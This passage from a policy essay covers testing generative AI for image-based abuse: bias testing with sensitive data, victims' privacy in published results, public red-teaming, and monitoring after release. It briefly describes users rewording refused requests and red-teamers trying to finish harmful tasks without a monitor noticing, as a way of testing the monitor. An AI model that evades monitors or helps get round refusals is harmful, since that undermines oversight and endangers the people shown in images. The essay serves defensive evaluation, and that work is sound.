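The new regulation removes one obstacle to testing by group. It allows more AI companies to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. EU law treats ethnicity, religion and health as sensitive, but not sex or age, so a company should not need this permission to record the sex and age of its volunteers.

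### Victims' privacy and abusers' use of the results

Records of real abuse contain the victims' faces and sometimes their names. Shultz and colleagues avoided adding to the harm by sorting search results into categories without downloading or storing any sexual images. A developer could similarly keep long-term counts but not the pictures, except those it must preserve as evidence.

Counts of real cases can also identify people. If a table listed one female teacher in her fifties in a small town, her neighbours might guess who she was. Developers can merge such categories in the published table and give regulators the detailed figures. Laboratory results from volunteers are much less likely to identify anyone, so privacy is a weak reason to withhold them. If a group has few trials, the developer can publish the group's result with its wide uncertainty interval or combine results from several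 rounds of testing on the same model.

If a developer worries that abusers will use the table to choose victims, it can fix the fault first and then publish the rates without the successful prompts. If the fix will take a long time, the developer could give the full results to a regulator and publish them after a fixed period. Without a fixed deadline, a company could cite the danger from abusers for as long as the results were embarrassing. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes host access-controlled repositories for the plans of sensitive uplift studies. Such repositories could also hold results broken down by target.

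### Public red-teaming and monitoring after release

People outside a company may think of threats that its staff have missed. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and three public events. Organisers typically give a group of people access to a system, ask them to provoke bad behaviour and analyse the results. These events also teach the public how AI systems fail.

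The main weakness of public evaluations is their timing. Singh and colleagues observe that the public evaluates systems companies have already built but has little say during development. Participants might discover that an editing button can be used to undress people in photographs, but they come too late to ask why it should appear under every stranger's picture. When first planning the feature, a developer could pay an organisation for victims of image-based abuse to advise on it.

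Participants can find a fault, but because they choose their own attacks, the developer then needs a controlled test to learn whom the fault affects most.

After release, a developer can replace the mix of misuse attempts it assumed with the mix it observes. To do this, it would need to sample refused requests as well as fulfilled ones. It should also accept complaints from people without accounts, because the person shown in an image is often not a user.

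Scale's researchers recommend monitoring a user's activity over time, not just single requests. A man who rewords the same request about one photograph ten times is easier to recognise from the series than from any one message. They also suggest testing the monitor by having red-teamers try to complete a harmful task without being detected. Neither method works once people run a downloaded model on their own computers, so developers of open-weight models have to rely much more on tests before release.

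Monitoring also achieves little if nobody acts on it, as X's delay in restricting Grok showed. Before release, a developer should set the compliance rate that, if reached for any group, will make it switch the feature off, and name the person with the authority to do so.
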